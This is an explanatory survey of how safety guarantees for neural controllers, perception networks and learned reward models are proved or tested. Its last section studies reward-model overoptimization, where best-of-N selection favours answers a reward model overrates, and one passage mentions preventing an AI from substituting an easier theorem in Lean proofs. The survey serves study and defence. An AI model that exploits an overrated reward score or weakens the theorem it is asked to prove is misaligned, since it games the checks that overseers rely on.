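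Much of this is because the other cars in the training simulator almost never brake hard. In a separate test with an emergency stop ahead, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. A run-time filter built from the same monitor formula prevented all of those crashes.

They then trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 units, and exposed it to far more emergency stops. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier found 11,059 unsafe regions in 1.9 hours, and simulations started from those regions produced thousands of crashes. The envelope and the method were sound both times, but neither network satisfied the assumption.

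### Following the whole system for a limited time

Proving that an envelope is safe requires a good understanding of the system, which *reachability analysis* avoids. It takes a set of starting states, computes where the network and the physics together could take them in one control step, encloses those states in a simple shape, and repeats. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), the final output is the set of states that the system can enter within a bounded time.

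The enclosure is always somewhat too large, and the excess carries over into the next step. If each step made the shape 10% wider than necessary, it would be more than 100 times too wide after 50 steps. Teuber and colleagues say that such guarantees typically cover seconds rather than minutes or hours. That may be enough for a parking maneuver, but cruise control has to be safe for a trip of any length. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) also uses invariants for this reason, although it treats time as separate steps.

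### Certificates that are themselves networks

If no envelope exists, engineers can train a second network as a certificate, a function whose properties form the core of a proof. Three kinds are common. A *Lyapunov function* is 0 at the target state, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step, which shows that the system settles at the target. A *barrier function* marks out a region that the system never leaves. A *contraction metric* is a distance measure under which any two runs keep getting closer.

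For the toy car with v = −p/2 and a decision every second, V(p) = p is a Lyapunov function with the wall as the target, because p falls to p/2 each second. This proves that the car makes progress toward the wall, which membership in the envelope could not prove.

Training pushes the network toward these conditions only at sampled states, but the proof requires them at every state in a region. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how a leading verifier checks this. The verifier combines the controller, the physics and the certificate into one formula, such as V(now) − V(next), and computes a lower bound for it over a box of states. If the bound is positive, the condition holds throughout the box. Otherwise, the verifier splits the box and repeats the calculation on each part.

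The formula x² − x + 0.3 shows why splitting is necessary. Between 0 and 1 it never falls below 0.05. But bounding its terms separately gives at least 0 for x² and at least −1 for −x, so the total bound is −0.7, which is too low to prove that the formula is positive. If the range is split into 25 equal pieces, the same method gives a positive bound on each piece. Splitting the range of each of six variables this finely would produce 244 million boxes. Alpha-beta-CROWN uses better bounds, splits only where necessary, and handles tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor, but the number of variables remains a serious obstacle.

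Davydov (2025), in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, looks for a test of contraction that takes less computation. Contraction requires a matrix inequality to hold at infinitely many states. He bounds every entry of the matrix over a whole box of states and then checks the largest eigenvalue of a single constant matrix. Passing this test guarantees that the inequality holds throughout the box, though some valid certificates may fail it. He used the test to train a controller and a contraction metric together for an inverted pendulum, and proved that they satisfy the contraction condition.

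Verification is still the bottleneck, even for this small system. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) calls it the main challenge in training neural Lyapunov functions and notes that interval methods often give useless bounds over large regions.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

How large a network can be verified depends mostly on how much of the input space the property covers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition that includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The properties checked for that classifier concern changes to the pixels of one particular image. The competition's safety certificates must hold over the entire state space, and those networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two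 to six inputs.

Controllers checked against a proven set of safe actions belong to the second group. Teuber and colleagues' largest network had 270 ReLU units, and they knew of no comparable work on unlimited-time safety for networks with more than 30. That size is enough for compact controllers but far too small for a network that drives from camera images.

Properties of single images can also be hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues report a trial of the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN on 60,000 problems involving six image classifiers trained to be robust, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. It timed out on 5% of the problems overall and on 14% for one classifier.

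Deep networks pose a separate problem because verifying them exhausts memory. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) applies the assume-guarantee rule inside the network. Its tool, CoVeNN, splits the network into consecutive parts, proves bounds on the first part's output, and assumes those bounds when verifying the next part.

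Finding suitable bounds takes some trial and error. In one example, two numbers pass from the first half of a network to the second. A quick calculation proves that they lie within ±5 and ±10, but these bounds are too loose to prove anything useful about the second half. Sampled values stay within ±2 and ±4. CoVeNN guesses bounds in between, ±3 and ±5, but the verifier can't prove them. Its partial result does show that ±4 and ±7 are correct. Those bounds are tight enough to prove the property for the second half, so the whole network has it.

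The verifier NeuralSAT solved 14 of 140 problems by itself and 95 within CoVeNN, on networks of up to 110 layers and 706,000 parameters. The other 45 remained unsolved because CoVeNN can confirm a property but never refute one. Its memory tests again used small changes to single images, so the gain in depth doesn't yet show that large controllers can be verified over all their states.

### Assumptions about physics, sensing and arithmetic

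Like a safety filter's guarantee, this proof depends on an accurate model of the machine and on a controller that acts in time. Even a simulator may not match the model. Prebet and colleagues found that the "brake" command in their simulator's default settings only lowered the target speed by 5 metres per second, so a car going 10 with a target of 20 would get a new target of 15 and speed up. They had to switch to another setting before the proof applied to the simulation. Later, 221 simulated runs ended in a crash despite emergency braking, which the proof rules out. These crashes happened because the simulator moved the cars in steps that were too coarse, and they disappeared with finer steps. In another project, the error could just as well be in the model.

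VerSAILLE's examples feed the network the true positions and speeds. A model can include sensor errors, but this reduces the error allowed in the network's output. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that must stay on a road in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. The network receives the current reading x₀ and the previous one x₁, and its steering correction must be within 1.25 of x₁ − 2x₀.

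The 1.25 limit on the network's deviation follows from the car's equations. With exact sensors and a correction of exactly x₁ − 2x₀, the car's next distance from the middle of the road equals the latest change in the wind, which is at most 1. Sensor errors add at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the network's deviation adds less than 1.25, so the total stays below 3, the limit in this example. If the sensor error doubled to 0.5, it would add up to 1.5, and the network would have to stay within 0.5.

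A proof about a network that uses exact numbers may also not hold for the same network on the car's processor. Computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the precision and the order of operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision. Leaving a margin in the monitor formula would help if someone has bounded the rounding error.

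Verifiers have bugs too. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from alpha-beta-CROWN as incorrect or missing a counterexample. Mosaic's implementation builds on nnenum. The organizers would eventually like verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

The two halves of the argument must also be joined correctly. Daggitt and colleagues point out that this step was done with pen and paper in VerSAILLE. Their system, Vehicle, translates a single statement of the network's property for both the network verifier and the theorem prover, so the two versions stay consistent. They used it to prove that a medical device with a neural controller stays safe for unlimited time.

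Some of these assumptions can become false while the system runs. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) attach a monitor to each assumption and combine the monitors' outputs into a single confidence level that the guarantee currently applies. In two case studies, the combined monitors predicted safety violations and were better calibrated than the individual ones. They can give early warning of a violation, but they don't restore the proof when an assumption fails.

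## Test evidence and feedback loops

Network verifiers can't yet cover every input of a network that drives a vehicle using camera images, so engineers usually have to check their assumptions about such a network by testing it. Tests can show that the network seldom fails, but not that it never does.

### What passed tests establish

Suppose we test a distance network on 3,000 inputs, drawn independently from the conditions in which the car will drive, and it never overestimates by more than 2 metres. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, it would pass all 3,000 trials with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a higher rate would make this even less likely. The trials therefore show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general, n trials without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n, so a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many trials.

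The result holds only if the trials are independent and future inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. At ten frames a second, 3,000 consecutive frames from one drive cover five minutes. They share the same weather, road and perhaps obstacle, so they provide far less evidence than 3,000 independent trials.

A network that rarely fails on any one step can still fail during most runs. Suppose it fails on 1 step in 10,000 and runs 10 steps per second, or 36,000 an hour. If failures are independent across steps, the chance of an hour without failure is 0.9999³⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 3%, so about 97% of hour-long runs contain at least one failure.

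Real failures tend to cluster. If they come in bursts of 100, for example while the sun shines into the camera, the same rate gives only 0.036 bursts an hour, and about 3.5% of runs contain one. But each burst lasts ten seconds, which is long enough to cause a crash, while the car might recover from a single bad frame. The rate per step is the same whether failures are isolated or clustered, so the engineer can't use it to tell which is happening.

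Testing whole runs solves this problem. Each run is one trial, and the steps inside it may depend on each other in any way. If 300 independent hour-long runs contain no failure, the failure rate per run is below 1% at 95% confidence. A tester who assumed independent steps would need the same 300 hours of driving, about 10.8 million passed steps, to reach the same 1%. But the result applies only to the tested combination of network and controller, so engineers who change either have to repeat the tests.

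### Conformal prediction

A pass-or-fail test measures how often the network's error exceeds a chosen limit. *Conformal prediction* instead starts with a chosen probability of exceeding the limit and finds the limit that matches it.

Suppose a car predicts where a pedestrian will walk over the next few seconds. Engineers record 99 pedestrians who were not in the predictor's training data. For each one, they measure the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions. They sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest, say 0.8 metres. The car then treats everything within 0.8 metres of a predicted path as a place where the pedestrian may be.

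The next pedestrian adds a 100th error. The method assumes that all 100 errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and it exceeds the 90th smallest of the other 99 only if it is among the ten largest. The pedestrian therefore stays within 0.8 metres of the predicted path with probability at least 90%.

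The argument holds for any predictor, and a poor one only makes the radius larger. Independent draws from a single distribution are always exchangeable, so the exchangeability assumption is easy to meet if nothing changes between recording and use.

The 90% is an average over all the sets of recordings that the engineers might have made, so an unlucky set gives less. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a stricter cutoff. With 1,000 recordings, it takes roughly the 94th percentile instead of the 90th, so that the engineers can be 95% confident that their particular set gives at least 90%.

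### When the controller changes its own data

Pedestrians react to cars. If a car gets a new radius, it drives differently, so pedestrians walk differently, and the recorded errors no longer describe them. New recordings give another radius, which changes the driving again. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, calls this an endogenous distribution shift, because the controller itself causes it. (A system that picks whatever a learned score rates highest also shifts its own data.)

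Some planners avoid this problem by assuming that the paths of moving obstacles don't depend on what the robot does. *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) makes this assumption and describes it as common in robot planning. The assumption preserves the 90% guarantee, but it is hard to believe of pedestrians in front of a car.

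Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add a margin for the pedestrian's reaction. They update the car's plan in rounds and assume that changing the radius by 1 metre shifts the pedestrian's path by at most κ metres, where κ is known. Suppose the current radius is 2 metres, the radius computed from the latest recordings is 0.8 metres, and κ is 0.25. Switching to 0.8 metres would be unsafe, because the recorded pedestrians were reacting to a car that kept 2 metres clear. The next radius r must cover the 0.8 metres plus the possible reaction to the change, so r = 0.8 + 0.25 × (2 − r), which gives 1.04 metres.

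If the radius has to grow instead, κ must be below 1. Otherwise each extra metre of radius could cause at least another metre of movement, and the radius might never catch up with the movement. The paper's proof that the radius settles over many rounds requires κ below one third.

In a simulation with one car and one pedestrian, the corrected method kept coverage, the share of pedestrian paths inside the predicted region, at the 90% target while the radius shrank to about 0.78. Without the correction, coverage fell to near zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius had stabilized. Coverage also ended up near zero when the radius was calculated once and never updated.

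A second simulation, with one drone flying among five others, showed no such collapse. Every method avoided all collisions, with or without the correction. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had learned to avoid collisions while flying among drones that also avoided them, so they hardly reacted to changes in the plan. The corrected radius still shrank from 8 metres to about 1, even though κ was 0.6, which is too high for the convergence theorem to apply.

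The correction replaces exchangeability with an assumption about how strongly others react. This helps because a cautious engineer can choose a conservative κ, but someone still has to justify that value. The paper also describes how to estimate κ from data, in which case the guarantee depends on the estimate's accuracy.

Other methods for reactive environments guarantee less. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which applies a similar correction to several agents at once, notes that one earlier method is proven to converge but not to maintain coverage after each update, and that another controls only the long-run average miss rate.

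### Two parts that rely on each other

A camera network and its controller depend on each other in a similar way. The network is accurate while the car stays in states like those in the training data, and the controller keeps the car in such states while the network is accurate. Each part's guarantee depends on the other's, so the argument appears circular.

It is sound if each claim relies only on what has already happened. Three premises are enough:

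1. The car starts in a familiar state.
2. If the state at step t is familiar, the estimate at step t is accurate.
3. If the state at step t is familiar and the estimate is accurate, the state at step t + 1 is familiar.

The first estimate is accurate by premises 1 and 2. The second state is then familiar by premise 3, so the second estimate is accurate too. The same reasoning applies to each later step, so every estimate is accurate for as long as the car drives.

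The argument depends on the order in time. Without it, the premises would be only "if the estimates are accurate, the states are familiar" and "if the states are familiar, the estimates are accurate". Both are true of a car on an unfamiliar road with useless estimates, so they don't guarantee that the estimates are accurate or the states familiar.

The proof also requires the car to start in a familiar state, because otherwise the induction has no base case. If a gust of wind breaks premise 3 halfway through a trip, the proof covers only the part of the trip before the gust.

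In *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, Capucci and Myers (2026) state the rule for components in general. When a component is in a safe state, its output must satisfy its guarantee, and any input that satisfies its assumption must lead to another safe state. They prove that such components can be wired together, even in a loop, if their guarantees, together with any assumption about the outside world, imply each component's assumption. A loop is harmless because the output depends only on the current state, so an input can't affect the output until the next step.

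*Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) traces the idea of justifying circular contracts by induction over time to Misra and Chandy. Its contracts include time explicitly, so nobody has to decide which component comes first.

*Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Monir, Ait Si and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure for finding contracts that fit together for two coupled subsystems over a limited number of steps. The first subsystem computes the largest disturbance it can tolerate from the second. The second must then keep within this limit, and it computes the largest disturbance it can tolerate while doing so. It passes its own limit back to the first, and the exchange repeats until the limits stop changing. The paper proves that the contracts are correct if the procedure stops.

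### Why circular reasoning fails for liveness

Two automated cars meet at a narrow bridge. Each satisfies the contract "if the other car eventually moves, I eventually move". Both can wait forever without breaking their contracts, because then neither car's assumption comes true. The contracts therefore don't guarantee that either car will cross.

The induction doesn't help with liveness properties, because it works by ruling out a first bad step, and a liveness violation has no such step. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) describes the problem as both assumptions failing at the same time, and mentions a rule by McMillan under which some circular arguments about liveness are sound.

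A deadline alone doesn't ensure that two waiting cars will move. If each car must move within two seconds of the other, the requirement is a safety property, but both cars still satisfy it if neither ever moves. The proof needs one car to move without waiting for the other, for example under a rule that the car from the north goes first. The second car's deadline then starts from an event that is certain to happen.

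### The small-gain argument

In practice, networks don't switch from accurate to useless at a sharp boundary. They usually get worse gradually as the system moves away from the training data. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, therefore work with two numbers: the *deviation*, which is the distance from states in the training data, and the *error* of the network's estimate. Suppose that, in metres,

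- error ≤ 0.1 + 0.5 × deviation
- deviation ≤ 0.2 + 1.2 × error

where both quantities are the largest values over a run. The first line describes the network. Its error is at most 0.1 at the training points and grows by at most half a metre for every metre away from them. The second line describes the specified part. With perfect estimates the car would stray up to 0.2 metres, and the controller turns each metre of error into at most 1.2 metres of extra deviation.

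Putting the first line into the second gives

deviation ≤ 0.32 + 0.6 × deviation.

Subtracting 0.6 × deviation from both sides gives 0.4 × deviation ≤ 0.32, so the deviation is at most 0.8 metres. The error is then at most 0.5.

The subtraction is valid only if the deviation is finite, since an infinite deviation satisfies both lines. Induction over time shows that it is finite. If the deviation has never exceeded 0.8 metres up to some step, then no error so far has exceeded 0.5. The controller can react only to past estimates, so the next deviation is at most 0.2 + 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.8. A car that starts within 0.8 metres of the training data therefore stays within that distance.

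If the network's error grows by 0.9 per metre instead of 0.5, the combined inequality becomes deviation ≤ 0.32 + 1.08 × deviation. This is true of every deviation, so it gives no bound. The argument gives a bound only when the product of the two factors is below 1, which is called the *small-gain condition*. When the product is 0.6, an error shrinks each time it goes around the loop, but at 1.08 it may grow. The limits on κ in the pedestrian example come from the same condition, because κ measures how much a change in the radius can feed back into the radius through its effect on the pedestrian.

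A product below 1 isn't enough by itself when the first line holds only near the training data. If engineers have checked the line only up to 0.7 metres away, a deviation of 0.8 could carry the car to where the network's error has no known limit. Dean and colleagues' theorem therefore also requires the first line to hold over the full range of possible deviations, which in this example means up to at least 0.8 metres.

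The second factor belongs to the controller, so engineers can change it. With the worse network, lowering this factor from 1.2 to 1.0 reduces the product to 0.9, which limits the deviation to 3 metres. That bound is weak, and lowering the factor makes the controller react less to its estimates, so it follows its intended path less closely.

Dean and colleagues tested the idea in a driving simulator, where a network and a more conventional vision method each estimated the car's position from dashboard images. They also tested it in a simpler task with synthetic images. Controllers designed to satisfy the condition kept the system near the training data. Standard controllers, which treat the estimates as ordinary measurements, drove the system away from that data until the estimates failed.

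The first line still needs evidence. Dean and colleagues sample many states around each training point and take the largest observed growth in the error, plus a margin. The margin relies on the error changing smoothly between samples. They acknowledge that this may not hold for their conventional vision method when it fails to match features between images, although they saw no such failures with the safer controllers.

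### How much the condition leaves out

A system can fail the small-gain condition and still be stable. Suppose the deviation x becomes 0.9x + w at each step, where w is the network's correction. If the network outputs w = −0.5x, the deviation shrinks to 0.4x. But the small-gain condition uses only a bound on the size of w, here half the size of x, and ignores its direction. Under that bound, w could also be 0.5x, which would make the deviation grow to 1.4x.

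Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, describe the resulting trade-off. A small-gain test reduces the network to its Lipschitz constant, so it works for very deep networks but may reject many safe ones. A more detailed test describes every layer, and its size grows with the number of neurons. Their intermediate method keeps some of the interaction between the network and the machine, but the size of its final test depends only on the last two layers.

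Dean and colleagues prove that for a certain class of systems the condition is also necessary. Whenever it fails, they can construct an error function within the permitted limit that makes the system unstable. A stability proof for a system in this class that fails the condition must therefore use more facts about the network than how fast its error grows.

### Contracts backed by proofs and tests

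Most systems have some parts that engineers can prove correct and others that they can only test. *Probabilistic contracts* cover both by giving each contract a lower bound on the probability that it holds and a confidence in that bound. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that accepts Lean proofs, simulated tests and stated assumptions as evidence for contracts. The tool combines this evidence into a bound for the whole system and records which evidence supports that bound.

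The first case study is an emergency-braking system with three distance sensors: a radar, a laser and a camera with a learned component. The controller uses the median of the three readings. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer does so if there is no rain or snow, but nobody guarantees the camera's accuracy.

When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are within the error limit. The median is then within the limit whatever the camera outputs, because it can be too high only if at least two readings are too high, and too low only if at least two are too low. Both guarantees apply in 35% of the simulated scenes, so the tool tests only the other 65%.

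After eight hours of simulation, the tool showed with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%. Testing the whole system for eight hours gave a lower bound of 91.55% at the same confidence. The tool's combined method needed only 15 minutes to exceed 91.55%.

The second case study is a drone that flies along a wall in wind. It must never get too close to the wall or the floor, and it must move closer when it is too far away. Proofs, together with assumptions about the sensors and the drone's response to commands, cover 53% of the scenes. These scenes count as passes without simulation, so the same simulation budget covers about twice as many scenes. This lowered the bound on the failure rate from 0.39% to 0.19%, at 99.9% confidence.

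Vin and colleagues took a long time to write the proofs for the braking system by hand. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote the proofs for the drone in a few minutes. The verification tool generates the theorem statements and Lean checks the proofs, so an AI system can't substitute an easier theorem.

The percentages apply only to the simulator. In the braking study, the "camera" was the true distance plus a little random noise, so no real network was tested. The study assumed the manufacturers' guarantees and the strength of the brakes, and the method also assumes that its pieces of evidence are independent. Even if the 94.59% figure is correct, it allows a failure in about one run in 18. The studies are good evidence that proofs can save testing time, but they provide little evidence about whether any real car is safe.

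### Checking whether a guarantee applies somewhere new

A probability measured in one place may be wrong in another. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, add a separate check for this. Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the possible states into small cells. For each cell, record how often the vision system gives each estimate, and put a confidence interval around each frequency.
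2. Have a model checker find the lowest probability of success for any frequencies inside those intervals.
3. Collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that its frequencies also lie inside the intervals.

The resulting guarantee has two levels. With some confidence, the old model covers the new environment, and if it does, the system succeeds with at least the calculated probability.

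In one test, a simulated agent had to reach a waypoint using noisy estimates of its position. In four data sets from the original environment, the agent always succeeded, and the method's confidence that the model applied was between 65% and 78%. In ten environments with biased estimates, the agent succeeded in between 2.5% and 50.5% of runs, and the confidence was always zero. The method clearly detected these large changes, but Peper and colleagues left out smaller ones because they couldn't say with certainty whether the model still applied.

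The second test was mountain car, a standard problem in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from images. Peper and colleagues proved that the car succeeds with a probability of at least 99.91% from two example states, but in both, the car starts near the goal and is moving toward it at or close to top speed.

The calculated probability can depend heavily on the size of the cells. For the waypoint task, cells 1 unit wide gave a lower bound of 3.6%, and cells half as wide gave 99.98%. Large cells make the model checker allow for paths the real system never takes, so a low bound may be due to a coarse model rather than a dangerous system.

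The median confidence that Peper and colleagues report is a good warning sign, but it doesn't establish the guarantee. They calculate confidence separately for each cell and report the median because the lowest value often comes from a cell with very little data. But their theorem requires the model to be right in every cell at once. With a median of 70%, half the cells have a confidence of 70% or less, and the confidence that the model is right in every cell could be far lower.

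### Watching assumptions while the system runs

Engineers can also check an assumption during operation. The TaxiNet monitor had to do this without access to the airplane's true position. Predictions are easier to check, because a monitor can compare the position a car predicted for a pedestrian with the pedestrian's observed position a second later.

*Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses this advantage. While a robot is moving, the system tests whether the latest prediction errors still look exchangeable with the recorded ones. If they don't, it stops using the recorded errors and switches to adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts its safety margin as predictions succeed or fail.

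The robot can then keep going, but with a weaker guarantee. Adaptive conformal prediction keeps only the long-run average miss rate close to the target. With a target of 10% and ten predictions a second, an hour may contain 3,600 misses, and they could all fall within the same six minutes. A test for changes also needs some data before it can detect one, so the robot may act on outdated limits for a while.

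A proved bound can also serve as a monitor. In the small-gain example, if the premises hold, the deviation never exceeds 0.8 metres and the error never exceeds 0.5, so the network's estimate never puts the car more than 1.3 metres from the training data. An estimate above 1.3 metres means that at least one premise is false, and the car can then slow down or stop even if its true position is unknown. An estimate below 1.3 metres doesn't show that the premises hold, because a network that no longer tracks the road may keep reporting a deviation of 0.3 metres and never trigger the monitor.

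## Learned objectives under optimization

When the learned network is part of the objective, it scores the options and an optimizer picks the one with the highest score. An option can score highly because it is good or because the network overrates it, so the optimizer tends to favor overrated options. How much of the old guarantee survives depends on how large the network's errors are among the options the optimizer can reach. Those options may differ greatly from the ones on which engineers measured the error.

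### A bound on the error everywhere

Let r be the true reward of an option and s the network's score for it. Suppose that s and r never differ by more than δ. Let a be the option with the highest score and b the option with the highest true reward. Then:

1. r(a) ≥ s(a) − δ, because the network overrates a by at most δ.
2. s(a) ≥ s(b), because a has the highest score.
3. s(b) ≥ r(b) − δ, because the network underrates b by at most δ.

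Together these lines give r(a) ≥ r(b) − 2δ, so the optimizer loses at most 2δ. With δ = 0.1, a planner might choose a plan worth 0.71 that scores 0.81 over one worth 0.9 that scores 0.8, but it never loses more than 0.2, however thoroughly it searches.

The proof uses the error at only two options, a and b. Engineers can examine a only after the search has found it, and they don't know which option is b. In practice, they therefore need the bound to hold for every option the search could return. For a network that scores text, that means every text the system could produce. Tests usually show only that the error is small on average, which is a much weaker result.

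### A small average error

A language model, here called the base policy, can give many different answers to the same prompt, each with some probability. The *reward model* is a network that scores these answers. *Best-of-N sampling* draws N answers from the base policy and returns the one with the highest score.

Suppose that the reward model scores almost every answer correctly, and that these answers are worth anything from 0 to 0.9, with equal probability. One bad answer is worth 0 but scores 1. The base policy gives this answer once in 10,000 times, so the mean squared error is only 0.0001. Best-of-N sampling then has these results:

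| Answers sampled | Chance of returning the bad answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 0.00 |

The average score rises all the way down the table, so it can't be used to detect the problem. The bound of 2δ doesn't help either, because δ is 1, which makes the bound 2, and no answer is worth more than 0.9.

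A weaker guarantee does survive under best-of-N sampling, which returns any given answer with at most N times its probability under the base policy. The average error of the returned answers is therefore at most N times the base policy's average error. In this example, the bound is 0.01 for 100 samples, but for 10,000 samples it is 1, which is useless.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use an exact formula for the effect of N. If Q(u) is the average true reward of answers at score percentile u, written as a number from 0 to 1, best-of-N sampling achieves an average of

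∫ Q(u) N uᴺ⁻¹ du.

With N = 64 samples, about half of the weight lies on the top 1% of scores. A fault in the top 1/10,000 of scores has almost no effect until N approaches 10,000. Gui and colleagues conclude that a pool of test answers cannot certify an N larger than the size of the pool. A pool of 1,000 answers, for example, would miss the fault in the top 1/10,000 about 90% of the time.

### Coverage

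In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) asked how well any selection method can do with an imperfect reward model. The method can sample answers from the base policy and use their scores and probabilities, but not their true rewards. Its *regret* is the average true reward of some better policy, called the comparator, minus the method's own average true reward.

The answer depends on coverage, meaning how much probability the base policy gives to the comparator's answers. (This is different from coverage in conformal prediction.) Huang and colleagues measure coverage by a coefficient C, which is the comparator's probability for an answer divided by the base policy's, averaged over the comparator's answers. A large C means poor coverage. For example, if the comparator always gives the same answer and the base policy gives that answer a probability of 1%, then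 C = 100.

They prove that for any method there is a case in which the regret is at least

¼ √(C × ε²),

where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error under the base policy. With ε² = 0.0001, this is 0.025 for C = 100 and 0.25 for C = 10,000.

No method can avoid this loss. Suppose a base policy gives 10,000 answers with equal probability, and all of them get the same score. Each is worth its score except one, which is worth 1 more, so the mean squared error is again 0.0001. The method has no information that distinguishes the valuable answer from the others, so it almost always misses it, while a comparator that always gives that answer earns nearly 1 more.

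For best-of-N sampling, the regret is at most about

C × log(1/ε)/N + √(N × ε²)

if rewards lie between 0 and 1. More samples reduce the first term, because they make it likelier that a good answer is among them. But they increase the second, because they also make it likelier that an overrated answer is among them. Huang and colleagues show that even with the ideal N, the regret can be as large as about ε to the power of two thirds, where the best possible method achieves about ε. If ε is 0.001, that is 0.01 instead of 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms.

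Best-of-N sampling does about as well as the best method if no answer is much more likely under the comparator than under the base policy. This condition is stricter than a small C, which limits only the average ratio of the two probabilities.

### Pessimistic selection

The method that Huang and colleagues propose limits how much a high score can raise an answer's probability. It multiplies each answer's probability under the base policy by

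max(0, (s − λ)/β),

where β sets the degree of caution and λ is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm estimates λ from a batch of samples. It then goes through samples one by one and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight.

In the example above, β = 0.01 gives a λ of about 0.77, and the method never returns an answer that scores below λ. It returns the bad answer only 0.23% of the time, about 23 times as often as the base policy, and the average true reward is 0.85. Once there are enough samples to estimate λ, drawing more doesn't change these figures. Best-of-100 does slightly better, with an average true reward of 0.88, but an engineer who didn't know about the bad answer would have no reason to stop at 100 samples.

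This weighting is the exact solution when the objective is the average score minus β times a χ² divergence, which depends on the squared ratio between new and old probabilities. The more common KL penalty instead multiplies each probability by a number proportional to exp(s/β), and its results depend much more on β. In the example, lowering β from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the chance of the bad answer from 1.3% to 99.5% under the KL penalty, but only from 0.08% to 0.23% under the χ² penalty.

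With the right β, the pessimistic method matches the lower bound on regret up to a constant factor. That β depends on C and ε, which engineers may not know. A poorly chosen β weakens the guarantee, but the guarantee still doesn't get worse as N grows.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry (MMLU) and competition mathematics (MATH). The base policy was Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to this base policy, with up to 8,192 samples. The first number in each cell is for the pessimistic method and the second is for best-of-N sampling.

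| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

The pessimistic method clearly helped with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-N sampling gave worse answers than no selection. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favors the pessimistic method, because the table uses the best β for it but a fixed, very large N for best-of-N sampling. Huang and colleagues suspect that the gap is small because these answers are either right or wrong. In that case, their two notions of coverage coincide, and their theory predicts that best-of-N sampling with a well-chosen N is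 nearly optimal.

### Later selection rules

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) gives a simpler rule that also limits how far selection can depart from the base policy. The rule is to draw N answers and return a random one from the top 1/M by score, with M fixed as N grows. When N is large, no answer becomes more than about M times as likely as under the base policy. In the example, setting M = 100 returns the bad answer about 1% of the time and gives an average true reward of 0.89, for any large N.

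Sriraman and Block also dispute that best-of-N sampling is suboptimal. They judge methods by *win rate*, how often the returned answer is truly better than a fresh one from the base policy. They prove that, by this measure, best-of-N sampling with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and that the χ² method can do far worse than their own method. Win rate is a sensible measure for chat, where people can compare two answers but can't put a number on either. It works poorly for safety, because a disastrous answer and a slightly clumsy one both count as one lost comparison.

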